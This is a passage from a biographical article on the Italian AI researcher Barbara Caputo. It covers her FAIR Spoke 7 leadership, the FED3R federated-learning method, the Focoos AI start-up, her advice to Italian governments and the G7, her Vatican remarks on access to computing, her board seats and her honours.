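At least two students from the first intake have earned doctorates. Rai wrote a thesis on open-set segmentation, and Gabriele Tiboni, supervised by Tommasi, researched training robots in simulation before using them in the real world. Two theses aren't enough to tell how many of the 194 students finished, or whether the industry branch placed its graduates in industry.

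### FAIR and the two extremes of computing

FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) was far larger. The research ministry gave it 114.5 million euros from the PNRR, Italy's pandemic recovery plan, which the European Union helped finance. Politecnico di Torino's *FAIR Foundation for Artificial Intelligence is born* (2023) describes a partnership of 25 institutions and companies, with 350 researchers and plans to recruit 150 temporary researchers and 100 doctoral students. A foundation in Pisa manages the partnership, and ten "spokes" around the country each lead one theme.

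Turin leads Spoke 7, "Edge and Exascale AI", with 5.43 million euros, just under 5% of the total. Caputo's CV lists her as spoke leader from 2023 and includes the 5.4 million among the funding she has won, but that sum is the budget for the whole spoke, which extends well beyond her own group.

Politecnico di Torino's *Spoke 7* (2024), the programme of a workshop that Caputo opened, makes the case for designing algorithms around the hardware from the start. Standard AI methods are poorly suited to both edge devices and exascale machines. An edge device is a small computer close to where the data arises, such as a camera or a drone that analyses its own pictures, and it has too little memory and power for a large model. An exascale machine is a supercomputer capable of a billion billion calculations per second, but it is efficient only if the work divides neatly among thousands of processors.

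In its launch announcement, the university promised "a new type of supercomputing", but the work is mostly about algorithms, as is clear from a 2024 presentation by Tommasi in *Intelligenza Artificiale dall'Edge all'Exascale*. Quantisation makes a neural network smaller by storing each of its numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8, for example, cuts the memory the network needs to a quarter. Pruning also makes a network smaller, by removing connections that matter little. Tommasi and two colleagues developed a way to prune a network before training by estimating which connections will have the least influence on how it learns.

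Caputo co-developed a method for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without sending their pictures to a central computer. Each device usually trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model, which works badly when the data differ between devices. If one person photographs mainly dogs and another mainly cars, their devices send back conflicting changes.

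Her method, FED3R (2024), which she developed with Eros Fanì, Raffaello Camoriano and Marco Ciccone, avoids this problem in the network's last layer, where the classification takes place. It replaces the usual classifier with ridge regression, an older statistical technique that has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_k Z_k^{\top}Z_k+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_k Z_k^{\top}Y_k$$

Here $Z_k$ contains the features that an already trained network extracts from the pictures on device $k$, and $Y_k$ contains their correct labels. The number $\lambda$ keeps the weights $W$ small, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each device computes $Z_k^{\top}Z_k$ and $Z_k^{\top}Y_k$, and the central computer sums each product across devices. The sums are the same however the pictures are distributed, even if one person has all the dogs. The drawback is that the features stay fixed during this calculation, so the quality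 of the network that supplied them limits the result.

By 2024 the strand involved 29 professors in eight departments and had produced 74 publications, 59 of them conference papers and 15 journal articles, according to Tommasi. She counted 14 in core AI research venues, which suggests that much of the output applied AI to other fields. One would expect this from a project that includes departments of energy and structural engineering.

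### After the recovery money

FAIR's funding was temporary. Tommasi's presentation gave January 2026 as the project's end, but *FAIR*, a page of Politecnico di Torino's environmental engineering department, lists it as completed on 30 November 2025. The aerospace company Leonardo, an industrial partner, also reports that its part has ended. Some agreements on Caputo's staff page run into 2026, but these may cover only administration and final accounts.

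The foundation in Pisa was meant to outlast the project. Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR* describes the foundation's purpose as carrying out recovery-plan projects "and any subsequent funding". In December 2025 the partners met in Rome to review their work and discuss next steps. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, which led another spoke, reported on the meeting in *AI for the future of Italy* (2025). The report describes the foundation as continuing its work but names no new grant. Caputo's staff page doesn't list a successor to the Turin strand either.

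The research in Turin has other support. Google.org funds VANDAL's work on efficient and reliable models, which is close to the subject of Spoke 7. Tommasi's staff page at Politecnico di Torino lists her as scientific lead of a project on robots for the textile industry that runs until 2027. These grants go to particular groups and don't replace a budget that paid for work in eight departments.

### Focoos AI

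Focoos AI sells vision models that are small enough to run on a camera or a drone. Caputo co-founded the company as a university spin-off in November 2022 with Antonio Tavera, its chief executive, and Fabio Cermelli, its chief technology officer. Both men had already published with her. According to her CV, she became president in the spring of 2023, although its list of posts gives 2022 for both the founding and the presidency.

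The technology probably came out of earlier research on neural architecture search, in which a program proposes many designs for a network, estimates how accurate each would be and how much computing power it would need, and keeps those that best balance the two. Engineers otherwise do much of this by trial and error. In 2021 and 2022 Caputo led a Sony contract on architecture search for low-power devices, and she, Cermelli and Tavera are three of the five inventors on a patent for designing neural networks automatically. The incubator calls the company's technology "proprietary" but doesn't link it to that patent.

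Customers use a web platform to choose a ready-made model, adapt it to their own pictures and install it. A factory could, for instance, train a model to spot faulty parts and run it on the camera itself, which saves the cost of sending pictures to a data centre. *Focoos AI closes an investment round of €2.65 million* (2025), published by the university's start-up incubator, I3P, also mentions smart cities and satellite images as markets. In February 2025 the platform was still a test version for early users. By November, b2match's *Focoos AI*, a company profile for a trade event in Barcelona, described a service that covered everything from preparing training data to monitoring the finished model.

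I3P reports that the models are up to four times more efficient and ten times faster than "market standards". It doesn't name the competing models or the hardware, or say whether the smaller models lose accuracy. Without those details, the figures are advertising and much harder to assess than the results in Caputo's papers.

Galaxia, a state-backed fund for aerospace technology, invested in Focoos AI in August 2023. That December the company won the National Innovation Award, an Italian competition for start-ups from universities and incubators, from among 71 finalists. Its 2.65 million euro funding round closed in January 2025, according to Caputo's CV, and I3P announced it on 19 February. Galaxia led the round, with PiemonteNext, VC Partners, Vertis, Vento and Exor Ventures also investing. The CV lists the company's total funding as 3 million euros, so earlier support must have come to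 roughly 350,000 euros.

Public money supported both the company and the research around it. Galaxia and PiemonteNext belong to CDP Venture Capital, a state-backed investor. The research ministry, the university and Focoos AI shared the cost of a doctoral scholarship on vision models for edge devices, which Politecnico di Torino's *MUR DM 117/Focoos AI* (2023) advertised with Caputo as one of two contacts. Politecnico di Torino's *PNRR* (2023) offered a second scholarship, funded by FAIR, on nearly the same subject and with the same supervisor. Such close ties help research reach the market, but Caputo is both president of the company and leader of the publicly funded strand, so the university has good reason to keep the two roles clearly apart.

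In December 2025, I3P (2025) named Focoos AI joint start-up of the year with the supercapacitor maker Novac, as both completed their incubation. The prize is a modest endorsement because I3P awarded it to companies it had incubated. The announcement is the latest dated news of Focoos AI and gives no revenue or customer numbers. The research partnership behind the company continued into 2026, when Caputo, Cermelli and two colleagues had a paper accepted for a section of the CVPR conference in June. The paper is about adapting a segmentation model from a few example images, which is close to what the company's customers need to do.

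### Her university posts in 2026

As of October 2026, Caputo is a full professor in the Department of Control and Computer Engineering. She is responsible for a master's course on the fundamentals of AI, machine learning and deep learning in the 2026/27 academic year.

She is also the university's contact person for AI and machine learning. Her CV dates her appointment as the rector's representative on AI to 2020 in one entry and 2021 in another. Stefano Corgnati took over as rector in March 2024, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Verso PoliTO 2030* (2024), and her CV still listed the role in 2025. The current staff page defines the role more narrowly, as supporting the university's dealings with local, national and European government bodies.

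It is less certain whether Caputo still directs AI-H@PoliTo, a post last documented in 2025. IWEC described her as director in 2023, as did Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, Turin* in mid-2024, and her CV listed the post as current in 2025. Her staff page in October 2026 doesn't mention it. Staff pages can include such roles, as Tommasi's lists membership of another interdepartmental centre, but the omission is weak evidence that Caputo has stepped down.

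## Advice to governments, public statements and honours

Caputo had advised government bodies for years before she took charge of the university's dealings with them on AI. The record of this work is mostly membership lists and jointly written documents, which show which groups she belonged to but seldom what she contributed. Her own views are easier to find in her speeches, especially one she gave at the Vatican in December 2023.

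### Three Italian strategies

Her advisory work began at AgID, the agency that promotes digital technology in Italy's public administration. She served on its AI task force in 2017 and 2018, one of 30 experts according to Aspenia Online's undated author biography, *Barbara Caputo*. The task force published a white paper on AI in public services in March 2018. Her staff page at Politecnico di Torino lists her as contract lead for an agreement between AgID and the university that runs from 2023 to 2026. *Curriculum Vitae di Barbara Caputo* also lists an expert group at the education ministry in 2019, but nothing the group produced.

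Italy drew up plans for AI three times between 2019 and 2024, each time with a different group of experts. Short biographies run these groups together. The Aspenia biography credits the industry ministry's 30 experts with writing "the Italian Strategy on AI". Caputo's CV puts those 30 and a later group of nine in one sentence, which reads as if both had developed the strategy for 2022 to 2024. The groups and their documents were separate:

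| Document | Date | Experts | Caputo's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for an Italian AI strategy | July 2019, with a later version in 2020 | 30, chosen by the industry ministry | Member, 2019 to 2020 |
| Strategic programme for 2022 to 2024 | November 2021 | 9, working with three ministries | Member, 2021 to 2022 |
| Strategy for 2024 to 2026 | July 2024 | 14, coordinated by Gianluigi Greco | None listed in her CV |

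The industry ministry (Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico, MISE) set up its group at the end of 2018 to study the state of AI and make proposals, according to a ministry consultation paper. MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019) runs to 106 pages and opens with a chapter on the opportunities and risks of AI. It contains the experts' proposals for a strategy, not the strategy itself. The similarly named *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* followed in September 2020, with chapters on companies, public administration, citizens, skills and data.

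According to the Italian Government's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, the 2020 version of the proposals concentrated on raising the country's productivity, and its recommendations went into the programme that the government adopted in 2021.

Caputo's clearest claim is to have contributed to the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021), which names her among the nine members of its working group. It describes the three ministries as the developers and acknowledges the group's "valuable contribution". Her CV makes the slightly stronger claim that the experts developed the strategy. The programme lists the members alphabetically and does not indicate who contributed what. It set six objectives and 11 priority sectors, and the planned measures included attracting talent and increasing research funding. The government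 also created a permanent working group on AI to monitor progress, according to its press release.

Caputo later led a strand of FAIR, a research partnership that one of those three ministries funded. Such overlaps are common because governments usually ask working researchers for advice on research policy, but an overlap is still a reason not to assume the advice is disinterested.

By 2024 the programme was expiring, and the government judged that AI had changed too much since 2021 for a simple extension. A new committee under Greco, a professor of computer science, wrote the 2024 to 2026 strategy, which AgID (2024) announced on 22 July 2024. Caputo's CV lists several smaller advisory posts from that year but not this committee, so she was probably not a member.

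### International groups

From 2020 to 2022, Caputo represented Italy in the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. Her CV doesn't list any report or project from that post. The Partnership has since joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, as OECD (2025) noted in its summary of a November 2024 meeting.

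Her work for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, led to a far more substantial document. In 2024, during Italy's presidency, the group's finance ministers and central bank governors appointed eight experts to study how AI would affect the economy and the financial system. Luis Videgaray of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the panel, whose members included the economist Philippe Aghion and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The ministers and governors received the report on 19 December 2024, according to the newsletter item *Artificial Intelligence and economic and financial policymaking*.

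*Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policy Making* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) starts from experts' disagreement about how far AI will improve. Much of the dispute is about scaling laws, the observed pattern that models get better as developers add data and computing power. If the pattern holds, AI systems that plan and reason could arrive soon, and the rising cost of building them could leave only a few companies in the market. If it weakens, the economic disruption would be slower and companies would find it easier to compete.

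The panel advised governments to prepare for three scenarios. In the first, gradual progress causes limited disruption. The other two involve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of task. In one, it comes close to human level after 20 years. In the other, it develops within three to five years and brings dramatic economic changes. The panel's ten recommendations include recruiting AI expertise quickly, strengthening cybersecurity immediately and monitoring the labour market. The panel also warned that if many banks relied on similar AI systems, they could all make the same mistake at once. The estimates it cited of AI's effect on productivity varied too widely for budget planning, from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points a year.

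According to a note at the front, individual members may not endorse every point, so the report can't be taken as a statement of Caputo's own opinions. Two passages are close to her work, though. The panel judged that general-purpose household robots, the goal behind the ERC project she had begun nine years earlier, were "not imminent". It was much more positive about running AI on edge devices, which it called "a significant leap forward". That is also the business of Focoos AI, but the list of panel members gives only her university post.

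### At the Vatican

On 14 December 2023 the Vatican presented Pope Francis's message on AI and peace for the World Day of Peace. Caputo spoke at the press conference with Cardinal Michael Czerny, the theologian Riccardo Lufrani and Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon. The Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa per la presentazione del Messaggio del Santo Padre Francesco* (2023) contains the full text of her remarks and introduces her as both a professor and president of Focoos AI.

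She spoke mainly as a teacher. She said teaching AI was a joy because, after many years in the laboratory, the subject was maturing and entering everyday life. It was a privilege because the audience had widened from university students to workers who need new skills and citizens who want to understand the changes around them. It was also a responsibility because today's students will build, use and control the technology. New results appear daily, so teachers have to update their courses quickly, but she thought they should add only material that brings real knowledge and not give in to fashion, waves of emotion or the "by now enormous" economic interests.

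Caputo argued mainly that everyone who wants to learn AI should have an equal opportunity to do so, which requires adequate computing power. Students who can write, train and run the algorithms reach a radically different level of understanding from those who can't, particularly with generative AI, which produces text or images. Yet too few universities have the machines. Supercomputers are expensive to build and, because they use so much energy, to run. They are therefore scarce and mainly support private research and development, leaving less for university teaching, often even when public money paid for them.

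She connected this to the Pope's wish that everyone's voice be heard. People from every part of the world can influence how AI develops only if some of them have the technical knowledge to help build it, bringing their own history and culture to the work. She therefore asked for good technical training for all young women and men who want it. She said AI will be true progress for humanity only when deep technical knowledge of it is no longer "the domain of a few".

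Caputo did not say how many universities lack computing power or how much of the public machines' time goes to private work. The cost of the largest models is better documented. Videgaray and colleagues cited estimates of 78 million dollars for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and 191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The same G7 report, however, contains evidence for the best reply to her. Meta had released capable models free of charge, and OpenAI's price for GPT-4-level performance had fallen in 18 months from 180 dollars to less than one dollar per million tokens (pieces of words). Students at a poor university can therefore use an advanced model, and adapt a small one, without a supercomputer. This weakens her argument about access to AI but not her argument about understanding it, because someone who has only typed questions into a finished model has learned little about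 how to build one.

Cardinal Czerny called for effective national rules, multilateral agreements and binding treaties, and said that people most feared the use of AI in war. Caputo discussed neither weapons nor regulation. Tiziana Campisi's report for the Vatican's news service, *Cardinal Czerny* (2023), covers the cardinal's points at length but mentions Caputo only as one of the speakers.

### National models and "muscular" AI

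A few weeks before the Vatican event, Caputo took part in a round table for her university's alumni. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Alumni Convention* (2023), she described AI as "the large-scale automation of digital data" and suggested that Italy could follow France in developing its own language models. She cited Mistral AI, a French start-up that had released an open model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. She thought Turin could do something similar with "a strategic and targeted approach".

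The usual objection is that Europe is too far behind and the costs are too high. Videgaray and colleagues cited estimates that training a single leading model could cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In Euronews' *Europa può ancora vincere la prossima corsa tecnologica* (2026), António Campinos, president of the European Patent Office, said Europe had "more or less lost" the global AI race, but thought it could still do well in the next technological revolution if it removed barriers within its single market.

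Caputo's suggestion was more modest than competing for the lead, since a 7-billion-parameter model is far smaller and cheaper than the largest ones. Italian organisations have built their own language models. *Artificial intelligence industry in Italy* lists Minerva from Sapienza University, Velvet from the company Almawave, and Vitruvian-1 from the company ASC27. So the suggestion was feasible, but the existence of these models doesn't show that they can compete with foreign ones.

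She returned to the subject of computing power in a lecture in Lugano, Switzerland, on 17 February 2025. The invitation, Fondazione Möbius' *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), summarises the argument. AI has always needed data, algorithms and computers, but it has now become "very muscular", and whoever has the most data, processors and researchers wins. Society needs more experts, and universities can hardly train them without the computers. The invitation proposes "frugal" AI as the solution, and also calls for large computing infrastructure.

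These two demands are in tension, but they are compatible if universities use the big machines to train people and to develop models that later run on small ones, which is roughly the programme of Spoke 7. Caputo's research on small models predates Focoos AI, but the company sells frugal AI, so she now has a financial interest in the argument for it.

Her most recent documented lecture was to officer cadets. The programme in Accademia Militare di Modena's *Intelligenza artificiale realtà, applicazione e futuro* (2026) lists it as the 20-minute opening lecture on 8 May 2026, before a panel called "Understanding". None of these documents contains a statement by Caputo on severe risks from AI, such as people losing control of it.

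### Boards and overlapping roles

Caputo also sits on company boards as an independent director, meaning a board member from outside the company's management. As of 2025, her CV listed directorships at the engineering company Teoresi; Reale Ites and its Spanish sister company, which provide computing services to an insurance group; and InfoCamere, which provides them to Italy's chambers of commerce. She was a director of the insurer Italiana Assicurazioni from 2021 to 2023.

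Her advisory seats in the same year were more varied:

- in business and finance, UniCredit's board for north-western Italy, the scientific board of Innotech Ersel and that of A&T, an automation and testing organisation;
- in research and publishing, the Danish Institute for Advanced Study and Egea, Bocconi University's publisher;
- in the non-profit and regional sector, Fondazione Koelliker and Piemonte Innova;
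- in government, the scientific committee of an observatory at the National Council for Economics and Labour, and an AI task force at Formez, which trains public employees.

More recently, Caputo joined the board of the national foundation for underwater technology. The defence ministry and its company Difesa Servizi founded it on 21 May 2025 to coordinate Italy's civil, industrial, scientific and military work under the sea. Caputo was one of four board members at the first meeting, in La Spezia on 14 July, according to Polo Nazionale della Dimensione Subacquea (2025). The president is Senator Roberta Pinotti, and the board was due to grow as other founders, including the research ministry and the universities, appointed members. Caputo's seat on the board probably explains why her CV is on the defence ministry's website.

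Several of her roles overlap, most clearly in her work with the chambers of commerce. In 2024 she was AI adviser to UnionCamere, their national association, while sitting on the board of InfoCamere. According to her CV, the two posts led her to design and run a programme through which AI start-ups supply products to the chambers. She was also president of an AI start-up, Focoos AI, at the time. The CV doesn't suggest that Focoos AI took part, but anyone running such a programme would need clear rules for keeping their own company out of the selection.

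She also advised City Green Light in 2024 on a proposal for a public-private partnership in AI and smart cities, one of the markets that Focoos AI hopes to serve. She holds an advisory seat at the bank UniCredit, while her staff page lists her as scientific lead of the university's agreement, running until 2032, with UniCredit's main Italian rival, Intesa Sanpaolo. Readers of her advice on AI in government, finance or cities should know which companies she works with, although these overlaps are not evidence of wrongdoing. Italy has few senior AI researchers, and companies and public bodies tend to ask the same ones for advice.

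### Honours

In 2021 the University of Southern Denmark awarded Caputo an honorary doctorate. According to her CV, the award was for her contributions to computer vision, while the university describes it more broadly as recognition of her work in AI and robotics. The university's website also lists her as an advisory board member.

Caputo won the 2024 Grand Prix Möbius for AI in the service of society and received it in February 2025, at her lecture in Lugano. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, director of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the speech in her honour. The same day, Swiss public radio broadcast an interview with her, RSI's *Intervista a Barbara Caputo, Grand Prix Möbius 2024 per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

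Among purely scientific honours, her CV lists best-paper awards in 2015 and 2017 at an international conference on image analysis and processing. It also describes her as one of the 100 most important women scientists in Italy, chosen for a project called "100 esperte". The Danish university dates her inclusion to 2016 and calls the project a database of distinguished women scholars, so being included is a sign of standing but not a ranking.

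In 2020 the Italian Disney comic *Topolino* published a story about a scientist called "Barb Quackut", a character based on Caputo.
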